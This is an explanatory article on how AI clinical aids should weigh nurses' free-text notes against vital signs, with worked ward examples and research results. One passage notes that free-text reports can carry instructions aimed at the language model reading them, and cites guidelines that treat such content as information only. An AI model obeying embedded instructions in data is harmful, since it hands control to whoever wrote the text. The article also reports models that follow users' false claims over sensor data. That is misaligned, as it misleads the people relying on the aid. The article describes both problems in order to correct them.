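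Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine inputs, including blood pressure, pulse and two blood tests. Physicians had admitted 86% of the patients, but only about 42% needed admission, meaning they required urgent treatment, died within 30 days or came back after being sent home. The physicians' decisions were right 55% of the time, while admitting only patients who scored above 7 would have been right 79% of the time.

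By that measure, the score could replace the physicians. But among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair would have increased the number of mistakes in 42 pairs and reduced it in only 2 (p < 0.001). It would have made no difference in the other 956, because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. The physicians' accuracy was low mostly because they were cautious. They admitted 99% of the patients who needed admission, while the score's cutoff of 7 would have caught only 73%.

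Later studies found similar patterns. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), for most Glasgow-Blatchford scores, physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes among patients with the same score. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), radiologists reading chest X-rays were no more accurate than algorithms on average but could improve the algorithms' predictions for nearly 30% of patients. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts ExpertTest to college advisers, who express their judgments as actions rather than predictions.

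In the ward example, the nurse's note can replace the physician's decision in the test. The tester can also match patients on the aid's risk estimate instead of its inputs, a special case that Alur and colleagues mention, so that the test works for an aid that already receives the note. If the aid gives the note a weight of 0.3, patients with normal vital signs and a note get an estimate of 4.3%, but 13.6% of them get worse. If the aid is otherwise accurate, about 4.3% of other patients with that estimate get worse. The note would still predict the outcome among patients with equal estimates, which means that the aid has underused it. If the aid gave the note too much weight, patients with notes would do better than others with the same estimate, so the tester should look for a difference in either direction.

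A p-value doesn't show how much the unused information could improve decisions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure this by comparing the best decisions possible with both the new information and the existing decisions to the best possible with the existing decisions alone. On the ward, a hospital would first have to decide how bad a missed patient is compared with an unnecessary visit. An improvement near zero would mean either that the notes are uninformative or that the aid already uses them fully.

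ExpertTest has limits that matter for free text. Exact matches are easy to find with nine simple inputs but nearly impossible with hundreds, so unless the tester matches on the risk estimate instead, the method suits simple scores better than fusion models. It also doesn't show where the extra information came from. The physicians may have asked patients about blood thinners, which the Glasgow-Blatchford score leaves out, and a new checkbox could record that without free text. Alur and colleagues also assume that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. If a nurse's note brings effective help, the treatment paradox described earlier could hide the nurse's expertise.

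## How to train and design for the right weight

When an AI aid discounts a nurse's note, developers should first use the tests described earlier to find the cause, then choose a remedy that addresses it. If the cause is inaccurate extraction, giving the note more weight would make matters worse.

| Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Joint training neglected the text encoder | Modality dropout, separate losses or gradient balancing |
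| The weight stays the same when a source gets better or worse | Weights that depend on quality |
| A language model ignores how reliable a source is | Training on generated cases with known reliabilities |
| A language model can't read the sensor data | Translation into words, or a separate model for the sensor |
| Nobody can inspect or set the weight | An explicit rule outside the model |
| The report is ambiguous | A follow-up question |

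None of these will help if the outcome label leaves out what nurses notice, so developers have to fix the label first.

### Training both encoders

Modality dropout hides one input in a random share of the training cases, which keeps the text encoder learning after the model has learned the vital signs. In the earlier example, learning the vital signs cut the error for one patient from 0.5 to 0.02. If training hides the vital signs 30% of the time and the text encoder has learned nothing yet, the average error for this patient is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.16, which gives the text encoder a training signal about eight times as strong.

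*Multimodal Prompt Learning with Irregular EHRs for Robust Monitoring of Critical Care* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to predict deaths from intensive-care notes and measurements. When training removes one input, the model generates a stand-in from the other and adds a marker to distinguish it from real data. Without the marker, the model might treat generated vital signs as measured ones.

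Dropout mainly helps with the kind of gap it imitates. One of the models Zheng and colleagues tested was trained with a share of dropped inputs that gradually rose to 40%. This helped when up to 40% of inputs were missing, but it didn't protect the model against gaps within a signal. With half of each signal missing, the model's F1 score for recognizing sleep stages fell from 0.698 to 0.443.

More importantly for human reports, a model trained with dropout learns to use the note when the vital signs are missing but may still ignore it when both are available. Dropout raises the note's evidence strength but may leave its integration weight too low. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (2026) similarly argues that balancing methods help neglected encoders during training but don't correct the model's bias toward one input when it makes predictions.

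Separate losses require each encoder to make its own prediction as well:

total error = error with both + λ × (error with the note alone + error with vital signs alone)

The text encoder then keeps learning as long as its own predictions are poor, even when the vital signs predict the outcome well. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the separate predictions count. The drawback of a high λ is that training rewards the encoder as much for learning "blood pressure dropping", which the monitor already records, as for learning "quieter than usual".

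Gradient balancing slows the encoder that is ahead or speeds up the one that is behind, so that the text encoder can learn before the vital-signs encoder has removed most of the error.

*BalanceBenchmark* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 methods on seven datasets. The table shows the accuracy of one method of each type on three of the datasets. CREMA-D has video and sound of actors expressing emotions, Food-101 has pictures and text about dishes, and CMU-MOSEI has video, sound and text.

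| Training | CREMA-D | Food-101 | CMU-MOSEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single input | 59.4% | 86.2% | 80.6% |
| Ordinary joint training | 65.5% | 91.7% | 79.0% |
| Dropping features of the dominant input (OPM) | 68.8% | 93.1% | 80.0% |
| Separate losses (MMPareto) | 80.0% | 92.8% | 81.2% |
| Gradient balancing (OGM) | 67.8% | 91.8% | 80.5% |

On CMU-MOSEI, only three of the 16 methods tested did better than text alone, and ordinary joint training did worse. Separate losses did best overall, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the dataset. Methods that adjust the optimization, including gradient balancing, needed on average about twice as much computation as methods that change the loss.

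Balancing may help most when an input fails. In *See-Saw Modality Balance* (2025), a gradient-balancing method for images and text raised the score on Food-101 from 76.0 to 80.3 with both inputs and from 13.0 to 25.5 with one removed. On a dataset of films, the score with both inputs fell from 44.1 to 43.2.

None of these comparisons used nursing notes, so they show that the methods can reduce neglect but not how much they would help on a ward.

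### Why equal use is the wrong target

Too much balancing can reduce accuracy. Xu and colleagues varied the settings of two balancing methods and measured how much each input contributed to accuracy. Reducing a large imbalance improved accuracy at first, but beyond a certain point further balancing lowered it, sometimes below that of ordinary joint training. They attribute this to the inputs containing different amounts of information.

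In the earlier example, averaging the patient's report of her weight with the bed scale's reading, each weighted by the inverse of its variance, gave a typical error of about 1.8 kg. Weighting the two equally would give 2.2 kg, which is worse than the 2 kg from the scale alone.

Wei, Luo and Luo (2025), in *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning*, apply the same inverse-variance formula to training. They adjust how fast each encoder learns so that the model's reliance on each input matches the inverse of that input's variance. On AVE, a dataset of short videos of events such as a dog barking, a model using only sound identified 62.2% of the events and one using only pictures identified 31.4%, while ordinary joint training reached 66.2%. Three gradient-balancing methods held back the sound encoder, which lowered accuracy to between 63.6% and 65.6%. The new method reached 72.9%,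 and its model relied about three times as much on sound as on pictures.

Part of the gain may come from the method's separate losses. On CREMA-D, separate losses alone raised accuracy from 58.8% to 67.2%, variance-based weighting alone raised it to 70.2%, and the full method reached 76.6%.

The method estimates variance from how confident an encoder's predictions are, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate may be inaccurate. The method would give too much weight to an encoder that is confidently wrong, and too little to a text encoder that is uncertain only because it has had little chance to learn. Developers should therefore make sure that the text encoder has learned what it can before they use its uncertainty to set its weight.

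### Weights that change with the case

A source that is reliable on average can be useless in a particular case. In *Credibility-Aware Multi-Modal Fusion Using Probabilistic Circuits*, Sidheekh, Tenali and colleagues (2024) calculate a new weight for each source in every case. A separate model makes a prediction from each source. A probabilistic circuit, a type of model that can calculate exact probabilities even when some inputs are missing, then combines these predictions. A source's credibility is how much the combined prediction changes when the circuit leaves that source out.

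For the patient on the fictional ward, leaving out the note lowers the estimated risk from 13.6% to 2.6%, and leaving out the vital signs raises it to 24%. By a standard measure of the difference between probabilities, the note gets 79% of the total credibility and the vital signs get 21%.

One version of the method uses these shares to average the single-source predictions. For this patient it gives 0.79 × 24% + 0.21 × 2.6%, or about 19%, which is too high. The average is too low when both sources are worrying. Abnormal vital signs alone imply a risk of 13.6% and a worrying note alone implies 24%, but together they imply 49%, and an average of the two can't exceed 24%. A second version, which takes the prediction directly from the circuit, doesn't have this limit but needs more data.

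| Method | AV-MNIST | CUB | NYUD | SUN RGB-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights for every case | 66.0% | 91.3% | 64.1% | 51.8% |
| Credibility-weighted average | 70.4% | 92.5% | 68.5% | 58.0% |
| Direct prediction from the circuit | 72.2% | 91.7% | 57.6% | 53.5% |
| Small neural network | 72.4% | 89.7% | 63.6% | 54.6% |

The datasets combine pictures of digits with sound (AV-MNIST), photographs of birds with text (CUB), and color images with depth readings (the other two). The credibility-weighted average beat fixed weights on all four, although the gain on CUB was only about one of its 120 test images. The direct version did badly on NYUD, which has only 795 training examples.

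When the researchers mixed random noise into one source's predictions and retrained the circuit, that source's credibility fell, as it should. But false human reports aren't random noise, and this kind of credibility measures how much a source changes the prediction. A confident lie could therefore score highly, and an accurate report that repeats the monitor's data would score close to zero.

A simpler approach is to give the model facts about each source's quality, as the sepsis model described earlier does with the time since each measurement. A ward's aid could also record whether the nurse had seen the patient or was passing on what someone else had said. But each added fact divides the past cases into smaller groups, so the hospital needs more records to estimate the weights.

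### Training on cases with known reliability

Hospital records rarely show how reliable a particular nurse or sensor was, but developers can generate artificial cases in which they set the reliability themselves. For each case, a program sets whether the patient gets worse and assigns each source a reliability, such as 60% or 90%. It then generates a statement from each source, with that probability of being correct, and writes the case as text that includes either the reliabilities or each source's track record. If the two outcomes are equally likely and errors are equally common in both directions, a source that is right 60% of the time should move the log-odds by 0.41, and one that is right 90% of the time by 2.20. The cases should also include copied reports, missing reports and conflicts in both directions.

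Training with log loss rewards the correct weights. If the true risk given all the evidence is q and the model estimates p, its average loss is:

−q × ln(p) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

The slope of this function is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p). It is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the loss is lowest when p equals q, the true posterior (the probability after all the evidence). For the ward patients with a true risk of 13.6%, the average loss is 0.398 with the correct estimate, 0.467 with the discounted estimate of 4.3%, and 0.432 if the aid ignores the vital signs and estimates 24%.

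*Everything Is Prediction* explains that language models already train with log loss when they learn to predict the next word. The same article notes that real language models only partly behave like Bayesian predictors, since the order of examples in a prompt affects their predictions. Training may not reach the lowest possible loss, for the same reasons that joint training can leave an input underused.

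A model that reaches the target is optimal only for cases like those it trained on. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* defines Bayes-optimal prediction as an average over the training tasks. If nurses in the generated cases are right more often than real nurses, the model will give real nurses' reports too much weight. Generated cases can teach a model to use a stated reliability, but the hospital still has to supply the correct figure.

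In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested a related method. A language model had to recommend one of three flights to a simulated user in each of five rounds, learning the user's preferences from their choices. There were only 624 possible sets of preferences, so an ordinary program could use Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability of each. The researchers trained three small language models to imitate this program's recommendations, including its early mistakes, and trained other copies of the models on the correct answers for comparison.

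The table shows accuracy on new flights after five rounds. The Bayesian program reached 81%, and guessing would get 33%.

| Training | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| Correct answers | 61% | 62% | 53% |
| The Bayesian program's guesses | 76% | 75% | 68% |

Training on the program's guesses worked better than training on the correct answers, probably because the correct answer in an early round depends on preferences the user hasn't revealed yet, while the program's guess reflects only the available evidence. The equivalent on a ward would be to train on the calculated risk of 13.6% instead of on whether each patient happened to get worse.

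Qiu and colleagues report that the skill transferred to hotel recommendations and to shopping for real products online, a task too complex for an exact Bayesian program. The shopping result is encouraging because nobody can write an exact program for nursing notes either. But the simulated users always chose according to their preferences, so the models never had to learn how much to trust a source that might be wrong. The transfer was also between recommendation tasks, which are more like each other than like work on a hospital ward.

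### Correcting a language model from the inside

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct language models that followed a user's false claim instead of motion data. Their method requires no retraining and runs the model twice, once with the full prompt and once with only the question and answer options. It then mixes the internal states from the two runs in the layers where the user's claim has the most influence, which are mostly in the last fifth of the network.

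They compared this with asking the model to reason step by step and with translating the sensor data into words. The ranges cover both sets of motion items.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, motion | Llama-3.1-8B, motion | Qwen3-4B, health | Llama-3.1-8B, health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0% | 1.3–1.6% | 55.0% | 5.0% |
| Internal correction | 23.4–27.5% | 21.9–22.5% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 3.7–12.5% | 4.7–6.2% | 60.0% | 0% |
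| Translation into words | 5.0–6.2% | 14.1–15.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |

The internal correction raised accuracy on motion data from 0–1.6% to 21.9–27.5%, far more than translation did, but that is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The second run contains neither the user's claim nor the sensor data, so mixing it in weakens the influence of both. The corrected models had probably stopped following the user without starting to use the sensor data.

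The correction always suppresses the user's claim, which helps in a benchmark where the claim is always false. If a model would otherwise always follow the user, and the correction reduces it to guessing, the correction lowers accuracy whenever users are right in more than a quarter of conflicts. Users are presumably right about pain or fatigue much more often than that.

When the prompt contained only sensor data, so there was no conflict, the method lowered accuracy from between 28.6% and 40.5% to between 23.0% and 29.0%. The extra run added 40 to 56 milliseconds, nearly doubling the response time, though developers could do some of the calculations in advance and store the results. The method also requires access to the model's internal state, which companies that offer models only as an online service don't provide. Zhang and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

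A more direct remedy for unreadable motion data is to train a separate model on it. That model could give the language model an easily readable result, like "walking, 92% probability". Developers would have to check that such probabilities are accurate, since language models sometimes follow the output of a faulty tool.

### Combining the evidence outside the model

Zhang and colleagues argue that designers should decide explicitly how much authority to give each source in each application. They suggest, for example, that a health monitor could rely on the heart-rate sensor to detect an irregular heartbeat but on the user's own report for how hard exercise feels.

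One way to do this is to use the language model only to read the report. For the 2 a.m. note, it would extract the claim (quieter than usual, dinner untouched), the source (the night nurse) and the basis (the nurse saw the patient and compared him with other nights). An ordinary formula would then add up the log-odds:

−2.94 (ward average) − 0.69 (normal vital signs) + 1.79 (note of concern) = −1.85

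This corresponds to a risk of 13.6%. Anyone can check the calculation, and the order of the sources doesn't affect the result. If a new study shows that such notes have a likelihood ratio of 4, the hospital can change one number without retraining anything.

Recording the basis for a nurse's concern helps prevent the formula from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose past records show a likelihood ratio of 9 for concern based on the nurse's own observation and 2 for concern based on the monitor. For a patient with normal vital signs, the first kind of note raises the estimated risk to 19% and the second to 5%, so only the first triggers an alarm with a 10% threshold.

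The extraction loses nuance, though. If the formula has a single category for concern, it can't distinguish one kind of worry from another, much as CONCERN's counts of nurses' actions can't. More categories would help, but each needs enough past cases to estimate a ratio. The language model may also misread the note or drop a detail that has no field.

A compromise is to let the language model read the whole note and score how worrying it is. The hospital then uses past outcomes to estimate how much each score should change the odds. This keeps more of the nuance, but nobody can fully inspect how the model reaches its score. The model must also score the note without the vital signs in its prompt, or the formula will count them twice.

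An explicit formula seems safer for an aid with few, familiar inputs, provided that staff can still read the original note. The case for a language model that weighs everything itself is stronger when reports vary too much for any list of categories to cover. Few hospitals have tested either approach on conflicts like the one in the ward example, so this preference is based on how easily each can be checked, not on results for patients.

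### Asking the nurse and showing the disagreement

If a note is ambiguous, the aid could ask whether the patient is usually quiet at this hour. Suppose the note has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 if the answer is yes and 12 if it is no. With normal vital signs, the risk would then be 3.8% or 24%. The question is worth the nurse's time because the answer determines whether a doctor should come. The aid shouldn't ask if both answers would lead to the same decision.

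Language models are not reliable at deciding when to ask for more information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested three models on 50 artificial medical cases, each presented at four levels of completeness. The models could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 tests, the models did not all make the same choice.

For one of them, Qwen 3.8 27B, the researchers also tested a version that could only diagnose or abstain. That version made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. Adding the option to ask or pass the case on prevented 14 of the wrong diagnoses, but also 43 of the correct ones. It turned 15 abstentions into correct diagnoses. The number of wrong diagnoses hardly changed, because new mistakes replaced most of those it prevented.

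The test probably understated the value of asking. Qwen still asked for more in half of the cases when it had the full record, and the test had nothing left to reveal, though a real nurse might have had an answer. But Qwen's questions weren't clearly useful either. It diagnosed correctly 43.8% of the time after a fact it had chosen and 38.1% after a randomly chosen one, a difference that could be due to chance. An explicit rule for when to ask, such as the one in the ward example, may therefore work better than leaving the decision to the model.

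The aid can also show the doctor that the vital signs and the nurse's note disagree, by displaying "2.6% from vital signs alone, 13.6% with the nurse's note" followed by the note itself. If it showed only 13.6%, the doctor couldn't tell this patient from one with abnormal vital signs and no information from the nurse, and the two may need different care. The display must make clear that the second figure already includes the note, or a doctor who reads the note may raise the estimate again and count the note twice.

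### Faked reports and false alarms

The main objection to giving reports more weight is that people would have more reason to fake them. A nurse who wants a doctor to come sooner could exaggerate, and an informant could invent a threat to get a rival arrested.

The correct weight already accounts for some exaggeration. Suppose nurses on the ward start writing notes of concern about 5% of the patients who wouldn't otherwise get one, whether or not they are getting worse. The share of patients with notes rises from 60% to 62% among those who get worse and from 10% to 14.5% among the others. The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 4.3, and the risk for a patient with normal vital signs and a note falls to 10.1%, barely enough to trigger an alarm. If nurses do this for 10% instead, the risk falls to 8.1% and the alarm doesn't go off. A hospital that regularly recalculates the ratio would lower the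 weight as exaggeration became more common.

An informant can send accurate reports for a year to build a good record, then send one false report when it matters most. Limiting how far any single source can change the odds helps, as does requiring independent confirmation. How much confirmation to require should depend on the action. A false note on a hospital ward takes a few minutes of a doctor's time, and the doctor can check the claim during the visit. A false report that leads to an arrest or an air strike does far more harm, so it should be confirmed before anyone acts on it. People can also tamper with sensors, so using sensor data doesn't remove the problem.

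Discounting all reports to deter liars also penalizes honest reporters. It may encourage exaggeration, because a nurse who learns that "quieter than usual" has no effect might write "hardly responding" next time.

Free-text reports carry another risk, because they can contain instructions to the language model reading them. Developers' published guidelines address this by separating information from the authority to give instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec treats tool outputs, attachments and quoted text as information only, by default. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the model should treat users as relatively, but not unconditionally, trusted adults. It also says the model may reasonably trust an established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be skeptical of unreliable websites. These defaults are sensible, but they don't settle how much weight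 a nurse's note should get relative to a monitor reading, so a hospital still has to decide that.

Contrary to the other objection, putting more weight on notes leads to fewer false alarms on the fictional ward. The table divides the ward's 1,000 patients into four groups and compares each group's true risk with the estimate of an aid that gives both a note and the absence of one an integration weight of 0.3.

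| Vital signs | Note of concern | Patients | Get worse | True risk | Discounted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Yes | 37 | 18 | 48.6% | 21.3% |
| Normal | Yes | 88 | 12 | 13.6% | 4.3% |
| Abnormal | No | 183 | 12 | 6.6% | 11.0% |
| Normal | No | 692 | 8 | 1.2% | 2.0% |

With the alarm threshold set at 10%, an aid that uses the correct weight raises the alarm for the first two groups. It finds 30 of the 50 patients who get worse, with 95 false alarms. The discounting aid raises the alarm for the first and third groups. It also finds 30, but with 190 false alarms, because it gives too little weight to the nurse's lack of concern.

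This result depends on the invented rates. A note multiplies the odds by 13.5 compared with no note, while abnormal vital signs multiply them by 6 compared with normal ones. If notes were the weaker evidence, or if nurses were often too busy to write any, the advantage could shrink or disappear.

Correct weights can still produce more alarms than staff can handle, especially when deterioration is rare. In the hospital where nurses scored their worry, even the highest score meant a risk of only 5.8%, so about 16 of every 17 alarms at that level would have been false. A hospital in that position should raise the alarm threshold or choose a response that takes less staff time, such as another set of vital signs an hour later. Lowering the weight of the notes would also reduce the alarms they cause, but it would rank patients' risk incorrectly.
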